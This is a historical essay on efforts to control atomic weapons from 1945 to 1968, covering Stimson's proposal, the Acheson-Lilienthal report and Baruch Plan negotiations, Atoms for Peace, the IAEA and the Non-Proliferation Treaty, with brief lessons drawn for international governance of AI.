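Moscow knew far more about the American atomic programme than Washington knew about the Soviet one. By the beginning of 1945, the historian David Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb*, Soviet intelligence had "a clear general picture" of the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, reported the planned date of the first test and the intention to use the bomb on Japan. But neither Stalin nor his closest colleagues understood before Hiroshima how much the weapon would matter in international politics, according to a summary of Holloway's research by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). After Hiroshima, Stalin told Igor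 Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, to ask for whatever he liked.

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that set up a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, his longtime security chief. Its tasks included "the development and production of an atomic bomb" and finding uranium at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Other Soviet organisations needed permission to interfere with the work or ask about it. Stalin also told Beria to organise spying abroad to learn more about atomic bombs and the uranium industry.

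Soviet designers made good use of what the spies collected. In June 1946 the USSR Council of Ministers (1946) told a new design bureau to develop two bombs, the first an analogue of the plutonium bomb the Americans had tested in New Mexico.

Stalin ordered the Soviet programme before the United States made any offer, so an offer would have had to persuade him to stop work already under way. He had a design that he knew would work, which made continuing more attractive to him than most Americans realised, and a deal would have had to give him correspondingly more.

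### Stimson's case for an early offer

In July 1945, Henry Stimson, Patterson's predecessor, gave Truman a paper suggesting that the United States go slowly on any Soviet participation and look for ways to use its atomic lead to bring about political reform in the Soviet Union. By September he had changed his mind. He opened his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September 1945, by explaining that the Soviets would resent a demand for reform so much that it would make reform less likely.

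Stimson argued that Britain was already in effect a partner in the bomb, so excluding the Soviet Union would create a hostile bloc and drive Moscow into a secret arms race, which might already have begun. He thought it mattered less whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether they were "willing and cooperative partners" by then. If the United States negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he argued, the Soviets would become more suspicious, work harder on their own bomb, and be less likely to agree to the lasting settlement that both countries would eventually need. Stimson accepted that an early approach might help the Soviets get the bomb a little sooner, but he thought this was the smaller risk.

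Under Stimson's proposal, the United States would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would impound the bombs it had if all three governments promised never to use one without the others' consent. It might also share what it learned about commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy. Stimson insisted that the United States should take the offer directly to Moscow after talking to the British, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a large group of small countries. As Patterson pointed out, the plan did not involve telling anyone how to build the weapon.

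The offer was generous in one respect, since a promise not to use the bomb without Soviet consent would have shared power with Moscow by giving it a veto over America's most powerful weapon. But Stimson's proposal left the impounded bombs on American soil, where the government could take them back, and the United States had very few to impound. If the deal broke down, the United States could restart its factories, while the Soviet Union would still be years from a first bomb. A freeze would have required Stalin to give up his programme and rely on American good faith.

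The United States would also have had to rely on Soviet good faith, because Stimson proposed no inspections. He argued that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". This fails as a general rule because, as with Fearon's gunslingers, each side may gain by betraying the other. But the United States could have risked a good deal of trust in 1945, because it would have kept its knowledge and its factories, and Soviet cheating could not have produced a bomb quickly.

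### The cabinet and the case against

Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson led the opposition. The minutes, in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), record him asking whether the United States should "give everything and receive nothing". He said that if it shared the atomic secret, then to be consistent it should also share every other military invention. He also recalled that the country had scrapped much of its navy after the previous war and then been caught unprepared by Japan. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to keep carrying a big stick.

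Stimson had opened the discussion by saying that there was no secret to give away, because it would come out anyway. Abe Fortas, the under secretary of the interior, said the secret would not last long once industry was using atomic energy. Truman said he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge and would not hand over industrial methods.

The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* calls the cabinet unenthusiastic, but the minutes suggest it was more evenly divided. Six people agreed with Stimson outright, three opposed him, and three wanted to wait or study further. It is less clear what the six were agreeing to, because most of the discussion was about whether to share information, and hardly anyone addressed Stimson's central idea of a direct bargain with Moscow to stop making bombs.

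In polls that month, about 70% of the public and more than 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed giving atomic secrets to other countries. Navy Secretary James Forrestal said that the bomb was "the property of the American people" and that the government could not give it away without their approval. A president who signed Stimson's bargain would have had trouble getting Congress to honour it, which gave Moscow another reason to discount the offer.

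The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, doubt that any bargain was available. In their account, Stalin was determined to have his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. Truman was willing to consider cooperation at first but found that it would ruin him politically, especially once the public learned of Soviet atomic spying. They also argue that partial cooperation would have protected nobody, since a country that hid even a small programme could threaten the rest. They are probably right about Stalin in the autumn of 1945, when he had just given the Soviet project unlimited resources, but nobody can be certain because Washington never put Stimson's terms to him.

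### From a direct offer to a United Nations commission

Secretary of State James Byrnes preferred to rely on the bomb to make the Soviets more tractable. He missed the cabinet meeting because he was trying this at a conference of foreign ministers in London, where it failed completely. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him at one point whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the conference ended with little progress. Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon but no more eager to negotiate about it, and in October he told colleagues that he would urge Truman to delay. When the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, told him that the United States should have approached Stalin a month earlier, Byrnes replied that he admired Oppenheimer as a scientist but did not think he knew the facts, according to the State Department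 (1945).

With the British and Canadian prime ministers due in Washington in November, Byrnes asked Bush to propose a policy within a week. Bush proposed a transfer in stages, in which countries would first open their laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchange practical knowledge while setting up inspections, and finally agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Byrnes wanted to know what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves suggested that it keep producing uranium and plutonium for now. Once talks had progressed far enough, the president could announce that bomb-making had stopped, and the material could be stored, open to inspection, as bars for use in power stations.

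Bush's plan dealt with verification, which Stimson had left out. It also put off the American concession that mattered most to Moscow, and it went through the United Nations (UN), which Stimson had advised against. Byrnes liked the plan partly because going through the UN spared him from dealing with the Soviets on substance. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a GovAI study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that support for radical schemes of control can be "tenuous and cynical", and Byrnes's support is a good example.

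Truman, Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada announced the policy on 15 November. In their declaration (Truman Library, 1945), they admitted that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb and that no safeguards could fully protect against a government determined to cheat. They offered to share basic science with any country that did the same, but would share the details of industrial use only once there were enforceable safeguards, because the same methods could produce bombs. A UN commission would work out the rest in separate stages, completing each before starting the next.

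The proposal's immediate offer was of little use to the Soviet Union, which already had much of the science and was stealing the rest. The part Moscow might have valued was conditional on inspections that nobody had designed.

Byrnes took the proposal to Moscow in December and was surprised to find the Soviets cooperative. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) records that Molotov agreed to sponsor the commission but wanted it to work under the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The next day, Byrnes objected that a commission able only to make recommendations needed no direction, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, suggested that the council might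 send it instructions only on security. The final agreement made the commission accountable to the council "in matters affecting security", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

The agreement was easy to reach because it committed neither side to anything. While the commission talked, the Americans could keep making bombs and the Soviets could keep trying to. But Time's *International Safety in a Package* reported that Byrnes ran into "a senatorial hornets' nest" at home. Inspection came last in the published list of stages, so Senator Arthur Vandenberg feared that the United States would have to disclose its secrets before anyone could check on the Soviets. The order of the stages was still in dispute when the commission took up the Baruch Plan in 1946.

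### Using the monopoly instead

Some people thought the United States should use its advantage before it disappeared. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy the atomic programme of any power it did not fully trust. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s for using the threat of war to press the Soviet Union to accept international control. Winston Churchill, then out of office, said in 1948 that the West should force a settlement while it alone had the bomb.

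Truman never adopted the idea. He lacked the weapons for the first few years, and when the stockpile grew, Harmon's committee found that a full atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender. An American ultimatum would have put Western Europe at risk, because the Soviet army could have occupied much of it in response. Many Americans would also have regarded an unprovoked attack as immoral, and American war plans assumed that the Soviet Union would strike first. Even then, the government would not commit itself in advance to using the bomb, nor would it promise Moscow never to use it. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, a draft from 1948, called it imprudent either to require or to forbid the use of any weapon in advance.

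The mistaken forecasts probably also reduced the pressure to attack. A leader has most reason to attack just before its rival catches up, and officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 did not know that 1949 was their last chance. Groves, who wanted to destroy a rival's programme early, was among those who thought the Soviets would take longest.

Threats short of war achieved little. When Stalin cut the land routes to West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade continued for ten more months, while an airlift kept the city supplied. Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look intimidated. A leader hoping to deter a war might accept that result, but Washington also wanted Stalin to give up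 his bomb programme, and his fear of looking weak was a serious obstacle to that.

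## The Baruch Plan, 1946 to 1949

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out what controls the United States should seek in the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. The committee brought in five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, chaired the group. Oppenheimer was its physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They spent seven weeks on the problem, visited the atomic plants, and to their own surprise agreed on a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, sets out that plan.

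### Ownership instead of inspection

The consultants began with the usual proposal of the time, that countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check, but they unanimously rejected it. Most of the steps that lead to a power station also lead to a bomb, so an inspector who found a uranium plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the product. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors to check its workers as well as its instruments. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, because they could not look for a factory that used a principle they had never heard of. Few good scientists would want such a job. Inspection would not end the rivalry either, since a country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to begin secret work itself.

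Barnard and colleagues proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Anyone else who mined uranium or built such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose, so inspectors would only have to discover that an operation existed. The consultants thought a secret programme running all the way from mine to bomb would be too big to hide. They could build the plan around uranium because it was the only natural substance known to sustain a chain reaction.

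The Authority would also do research, including on explosives, to attract able people and recognise new methods of making a bomb. Under licence, countries and companies would keep the safer activities, such as running small research reactors and power stations that used "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would have treated to make it useless for bombs. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to open the site.

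Denaturing was a weak point of the plan. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that it is not technically possible, although scientists then believed it was. Without it, the Authority would have had to run many more of the world's power stations itself.

The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country, so they proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations. If a government seized those on its territory, other governments would have a clear warning and similar plants within reach, so no country would be far ahead.

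This is a good answer to the commitment problem, because each state would have had little to gain by breaking its word. But it would work only once the system was finished. While the system was being built, most of the plants would still be in the United States. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that if the plan broke down partway, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." A Soviet official could reasonably have read the same sentence as a reason not to begin the plan.

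The consultants knew that the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan. They treated the order as a matter for diplomats, separate from whether the system would work once it was running. They insisted only that the Authority's first job be to find and control raw materials.

### How the United States would hand over its knowledge

The United States would share its knowledge in stages. Delegates at the UN would first learn enough theory to judge the proposals. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science when it was established, industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the bomb's design last.

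Acheson's committee, which included Groves, estimated that the first disclosure might save a capable country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme and would help a slower programme very little. The consultants compared what the delegates would need with seven leading scientists' list of atomic secrets the United States could safely publish. Everything the delegates needed was already public or something the scientists wanted to release eventually, even without an international agreement.

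The United States would therefore have lost little by making the early disclosures, and spies had already given Moscow more information than these would have. But Barnard and his colleagues warned that if excessive caution left the Authority with too little information, it might never begin work.

Acheson's committee wrote in a covering letter that the plan would require the United States to stop making atomic bombs at some stage, but not necessarily when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began operating. The American government would decide the date later.

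### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He kept the idea of an Authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. He also added his own terms when he spoke at the UN on 14 June 1946.

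Baruch's most conspicuous change was to add punishment. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, the consultants had deliberately avoided the subject because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties for possessing a bomb, making bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. He warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

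Baruch also wanted to abolish the veto over these punishments. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could block action by the Security Council, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed its own punishment. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes his alternative as simple majority rule.

Baruch was more explicit than the consultants about the order of steps. Under the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), once a system of control was working and punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how. Before a country gave up a winning weapon, Baruch said, "it must have more than words to reassure it." The United States would have to trust the Soviet Union once its own bombs were gone, so Baruch was raising on the leader's behalf a complaint that lagging powers usually make about leaders.

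Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would give up so little in the early stages that it could withdraw partway through with almost no loss. They list the early survey of Soviet resources among the features that made Baruch's plan harsher. But the consultants had also put raw materials first and left open the date for ending bomb production, so Baruch inherited much of this problem.

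### Gromyko's reply and the order of steps

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which proposed that all countries first agree to ban atomic weapons. They would destroy existing ones within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators severely, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the speech. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto would remain, would then organise the exchange of scientific information and work out how to make sure that countries kept the ban.

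*Soviet's Proposal*, another press report, records Gromyko later repeating that each nation would punish violators within its own borders. A government that secretly built a bomb would thus have been responsible for punishing itself.

The table shows what each side would have given up under the two plans.

| When | Baruch: United States | Baruch: Soviet Union | Gromyko: United States | Gromyko: Soviet Union |
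|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the talks | Some scientific information | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Soon after the treaty takes effect | Its veto over punishment, and more information | Its veto over punishment, and the secrecy of its uranium | All its bombs, and the right to make more | The right to make bombs |
| As control develops | Control of its plants, in steps | Control of its mines and plants, and so its bomb programme | Whatever later rules require | Whatever later rules require |
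| Once control is working | Its bombs, bomb production and remaining know-how | Nothing more | Nothing more | Nothing more |

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, explained why Moscow would dislike the order of steps in Baruch's plan. He argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both at once, after which the United States would decide whether to continue the game. If the Americans left, the Soviet Union could not take the information back. A survey of mines and plants would also have given American war planners, who were struggling to choose targets, much of the information they lacked. Meanwhile, as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* complained, the United States could keep making bombs for most of the process.

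The United States would have gone through Baruch's worldwide survey with a growing arsenal and the Soviet Union with none, even though the survey formally treated both countries alike. In Powell's terms, the laggard would have weakened its position early in return for a promise that the leader would keep only later, when the leader was much stronger.

American officials had an equally good reason to dislike Gromyko's sequence. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had agreed on inspections. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, and nobody could have verified whether it had stopped trying to make one. The ban would also have left the large Soviet army in place, when the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was counting on the bomb to help protect Western Europe.

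But the American loss would have been easier to reverse than the Soviet one. The United States had only nine bombs at the end of 1946, and it could have made more because Gromyko's ban did not cover the plants or knowledge needed to build them. The Soviet Union could not have made its uranium secret again. Gromyko's plan was dangerous because the United States might not have discovered in time that it needed to rebuild.

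### From the speeches to the vote

Baruch's colleagues at the UN quickly saw that his position on the veto would cause trouble. His speech went down well in public, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported much private criticism of this part of it. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch was fighting over something of little practical use. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could punish it only by threatening war, which they could do without the Security Council's permission. The three men were right about the military side, but a vote to punish the Soviet Union would also have given an American war the UN's approval. Moscow had reason to care about that because the United States could usually find a majority at the UN. By then, Zaidi and Dafoe suggest, Baruch had told the public so often that the veto mattered that he had little room to compromise.

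During the summer, Gromyko objected that no country had the right to insist on its own plan or no plan at all. He also said that nobody disputed the need for some kind of control, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946). The French delegate proposed asking the commission's scientists whether effective control was possible, and the commission agreed.

Soviet documents show that Moscow's position then shifted. Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes a letter that the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October. Skobeltsyn complained that the Soviet Union was on the defensive and seemed to be against verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

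Molotov spoke at the General Assembly the next day. He attacked the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, though American officials had expected him to be mild, and warned that other countries might answer American bombs with their own. The Americans replied that his own proposals did not mention international control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to add special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. His only comment was that control of atomic energy should be permanent and separate from control of other arms.

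Baruch submitted his final terms on 5 December 1946 and pressed for a vote before the end of the year. Gromyko sent Baruch's text to Moscow on 16 December (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). The next day he stopped taking part in the debate, saying he needed more time to study the proposals. The Soviet delegate was still not discussing the draft on 27 December, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946).

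The commission voted on 30 December. Gromyko returned to the debate and conceded only that inspectors could settle their daily business by majority vote. He would not give up the veto over punishment, and he asked the commission to go through Baruch's proposals item by item while it prepared a treaty banning atomic weapons. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto, then dropped the idea. Ten countries voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

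The New York Herald Tribune called the result a triumph for the American plan. Its reporter, Kihss (1946), wrote in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the veto over punishment was "the only major item of divergence." That was too hopeful, because Gromyko was still insisting that the ban come first in the speech Kihss was reporting. The plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

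### The talks run down

In March 1947 the Security Council asked the commission for a second report, and in June the Soviet Union submitted new proposals on control. The record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) shows that the council was discussing a third report by June 1948. The two sides had not agreed on which step came first. According to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Moscow instructed its delegates in November 1948 to answer a proposal for quotas on atomic production by saying that quotas were of no use unless countries also prohibited the weapons.

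On 29 July 1949 the commission's chairman sent another letter to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its bomb a month later, ending the monopoly that had been the basis for bargaining. By August 1951 the commission had been almost inactive for two years, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a news report from New York. Soviet delegates were willing to merge it with the UN's commission on conventional arms, provided nobody mentioned the Baruch Plan. The UN dissolved the atomic energy commission in 1952.

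### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any offer. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The cables show that Stalin approved inspection, but this committed him to little while the details remained vague and he kept his veto over punishment. Holloway concludes that the attention Stalin and Molotov paid to the talks does not mean they wanted an agreement, or even thought one possible.

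Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If so, Stalin refused partly because he doubted American promises, and a more believable offer might have mattered to him. But Gromyko's memory of his former chief's motives, four decades later, is weak evidence of what would have changed them.

Dropping the clause that removed the veto probably would not have produced a treaty, although others blame Baruch's terms for the failure. Soviet delegates did object to losing the veto, and their concessions on inspection show that they could move when their position looked bad. A more flexible negotiator could have given up the clause and lost little. But the Soviet instruction of November 1948, almost two years after the vote, still put prohibition first, and that demand had nothing to do with punishment, which was the subject of the veto clause.

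That instruction is better evidence for the view that the plan failed because of the order of steps. Gromyko made the same demand in June and December 1946, and Molotov made it in between. But the documents do not rule out the possibility that the Soviet government wanted no agreement and chose a demand it knew the Americans would reject.

The remaining explanation is that neither side negotiated in good faith. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team wanted a deal only if it required no real compromise, and wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame for failure. Skobeltsyn's letter was largely about how weak the Soviet position looked. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a sensible-looking counter-proposal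 was useful for that. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, however, introduces the plan as a serious attempt at control. That is a fair description of the consultants' work, but less so of the negotiations.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin's attitude alone was probably enough in 1946. But the order of steps deserves as much attention, because it would have been a serious obstacle even between two governments that wanted a deal.

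### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe studied this period for guidance on AI and other powerful technologies. They are struck that a proposal to hand a country's most powerful weapon to an international body, which would normally sound naive, became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. This was possible because people supported it for different reasons. Some wanted to prevent an arms race, while hard-headed officials such as Baruch thought they could support it without giving much away. Zaidi and Dafoe think such a plan may need the second group's support to become policy, but that group withdrew its support as soon as the Soviet Union rejected its terms.

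They also find that governments mostly acted without a clear strategy. The American public believed in a single "atomic secret" that the country could keep or give away, and scientists failed to correct this belief. Scientists had great influence over the design of the plan but much less over what politicians did with it. At the same time, Congress was arguing about who should control atomic energy at home. That dispute divided opinion on international control along party lines and exhausted the scientists.

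Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, because of a deeper conflict between openness and security. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a threat to the survival of the Soviet state. Even negotiating was risky, since the Americans might have revealed how few bombs they had and the Soviets might have revealed potential targets. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required a very different world, such as one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces.

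They caution that this is a single case, and that AI differs in ways that matter for staged plans. Once a country can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, more of them add little. AI has no obvious such point, so it may be harder to name a final stage at which both sides would feel safe. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong post that also looks to the plan for lessons about AI, says that in the Soviet view of the last stage, the United States was offering only a "pinky promise" to disarm eventually.

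### If the United States had stopped making bombs during the talks

Zaidi and Dafoe do not consider a smaller change, an American pause in bomb production during the talks. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan allowed for a pause, because Acheson's committee had let the government decide when production would stop. A pause would have directly answered *Pravda*'s complaint.

The American stockpile grew by only seven bombs in 1946, so a pause in production from Baruch's speech until the December vote would have meant about four fewer. An open-ended pause lasting until the Soviet test in 1949 would probably have meant well over a hundred fewer, while the Soviet programme continued. Moscow would have had good reason to prolong the negotiations. The pause would therefore have needed a time limit, with renewal depending on a Soviet step in return, such as letting the uranium survey begin.

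Moscow would also have needed a way to verify the pause. The United States could have stored its new uranium and plutonium where inspectors could see them, as Bush and Groves had suggested in 1945. But the inspectors could then have estimated how little material there was, and Groves's usual allies in Congress would have objected loudly.

As with Stimson's freeze, the United States could have restarted its plants whenever it liked. Stalin would most likely have accepted the benefit and carried on with his own bomb. But the exchange would have paired a halt in American bomb-making with the survey of Soviet uranium, whereas Baruch had put the survey first and the halt last, and Gromyko had put the halt before any inspection. If Stalin had then refused the survey, Washington would have forgone about four bombs but gained much better evidence that the order of steps was not his real objection.

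## Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the Soviet test of 1949, American officials began to worry about when the Soviet Union would have enough bombs to cripple the United States in one attack. NSC 68, a National Security Council paper of April 1950, put the number at 200, enough to destroy the 100 largest American cities if half the bombs missed. It projected that the Soviet Union would have that many by mid-1954. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), President Eisenhower made his Atoms for Peace proposal in large part to postpone that date.

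On 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed at the UN that the "governments principally involved" start giving uranium and fissile material, which could be used to make bombs, to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for use in farming, medicine and electricity generation, especially in countries short of power. This began Atoms for Peace, the largest attempt until then to share the benefits of nuclear technology. But the American monopoly had ended four years earlier, and most of the benefits were meant for countries much weaker than the Soviet Union. The programme is therefore better evidence of what strong states will give weak ones than of what a leader can offer its closest rival.

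### What the offer would have cost each side

Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs, in a passage Hall reprints in *The Agency Loses Its Initiator*, that the American share would come from "our then unequalled nuclear stockpile". An aide's first note on the idea proposed that the two countries each turn over "X kilograms".

When two countries give up equal amounts of fissile material, the one with the larger stock increases its relative lead. Suppose one country has 1,000 kilograms, its rival has 100, and each gives away 50. They are left with 950 and 50 kilograms, so the first country's lead grows from 10:1 to 19:1. Eisenhower left the ratio of contributions to private talks, and Moscow could have asked to give in proportion to its stock. Even then, giving up material would have delayed Moscow in reaching 200 bombs.

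Eisenhower and his staff called Atoms for Peace "Baruch by the backdoor". The plan needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and refusing it would make Moscow look bad in the poorer countries that stood to gain.

Lewis Strauss (1953), chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, advised in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* that the United States knew too little about Soviet stocks to make such an agreement practical yet. He also warned that hydrogen bombs would need far less fissile material for the same explosive power, so the plan might not delay the Soviet threat for long.

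The offer could still have been sincere, even though it would have burdened the Soviet Union more than the United States. Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Eisenhower wanted a small, fairly uncontroversial first agreement that might lead to more serious ones. Both sides would have given small amounts of material at the same time, which avoided the dispute over the order of steps that had hindered the Baruch Plan.

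Eisenhower's later proposal to stop producing fissile material for weapons also favored the United States. He noted that it would leave the country with a "very substantial nuclear capability", according to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*. The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin asked why his country should accept this when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. He was objecting to a freeze that would lock in a gap the Soviet Union could otherwise hope to close.

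### How Moscow came to join

The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* covers the talks that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In April 1954, Molotov gave the Americans a memorandum rejecting their plan. The Soviets argued that the contributions would be too small to reduce anyone's supply of bomb material, and that spreading power reactors would increase the world's total because reactors make it as a by-product. They also insisted that governments first agree never to use nuclear weapons.

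The objection about reactors was sound, because a reactor fuelled with uranium produces plutonium. Strauss had found a way to protect the donated uranium by diluting it so much that a thief would need a supertanker of liquid to make one bomb. But NuclearPolicy101 finds that neither he nor Eisenhower had considered this plutonium. The Americans replied that someone could devise safeguards, and that they would set up the agency without the Soviet Union if necessary.

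The United States began drafting the rules of the planned International Atomic Energy Agency with seven other countries, including the main uranium producers outside the Soviet bloc. Moscow then gave way in stages. In November 1954 it stopped making a ban on using nuclear weapons a condition for talks on peaceful uses. In July 1955 it offered the future agency 50 kilograms of fissile material, though it wanted each recipient to look after what it received. Experts from six countries met in Geneva that August to discuss how to keep civilian material out of bombs. On 1 October the Soviet government accepted that the agency should hold material itself and send inspectors to the countries it helped.

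Moscow had several reasons to change its mind. It could no longer prevent the agency's creation, and if it stayed out, it would have no say in how the agency worked. It was already starting its own programme of nuclear aid. The inspectors would visit countries that received help, so the Soviet Union did not face Baruch's demand that it open its own plants. Both rivals also disliked the idea of more countries getting the bomb. In a National Security Council discussion published by ICAAD, a human rights group, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser Harold Stassen said the Soviets feared that another country would start a war and draw in both powers, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed.

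These concessions also bear on why the Baruch Plan failed. Soviet delegates had insisted throughout those talks that a ban come first, but in 1954 Moscow dropped a similar demand within a year, once the proposed agreement required little of it. That suggests the earlier demand was at least partly a bargaining position, although Moscow had far less at stake in 1954.

Twelve delegations unanimously adopted a draft statute in April 1956, and the agency began work the next year. The draft kept little of Eisenhower's original idea. It allowed the agency to pool fissile material only if the main atomic powers later agreed on their contributions, according to a document at the National Security Archive. They never agreed to contributions large enough to reduce their arsenals.

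The United States had also proposed that countries receiving power reactors hand their used fuel, which contained plutonium, to the agency. India, the Soviet Union and others objected, although Moscow itself had pointed out the danger the proposal addressed, and Washington gave in. That left the agency with technical aid and inspections, and witnesses at congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 did not expect the inspections to catch everything. Even under strict rules, as much as 10% of nuclear fuel production could go unaccounted for.

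### The bargain of 1968

By 1968 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature that year and came into force in 1970, divides its members into nuclear states, defined as those that had tested a weapon before 1967, and non-nuclear states. The United States and the Soviet Union were therefore on the same side of the bargain, and they made their main promises to states that had no bomb.

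| Article | What it promises | Who makes the promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states make them | Nuclear states |
| II | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | All other members |
| III | To accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material | All other members |
| III | To export nuclear material and equipment to states without weapons only under IAEA checks | All members |
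| IV | To respect the right to peaceful nuclear technology and help others obtain it | All members, though mainly those that have the technology |
| V | To share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | Nuclear states |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All members, though only nuclear states have weapons to give up |

The nuclear states had strong reasons to keep the promise in Article I, because new nuclear powers would have made their own weapons less valuable and the world more dangerous for them. The other members therefore hardly needed a way to enforce it.

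Article III required little of the nuclear states, which did not have to accept inspections. The American government had considered opening its civilian reactors to inspectors in 1957. Strauss objected, according to another Council record at ICAAD, that this made no sense if the United States meant to use the reactors' plutonium for weapons. Countries with large nuclear industries, such as West Germany, later complained that inspections would put them at a commercial disadvantage. In 1967 President Johnson answered the complaint by offering to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear sites that had no importance for national security, an offer that did not limit the American arsenal.

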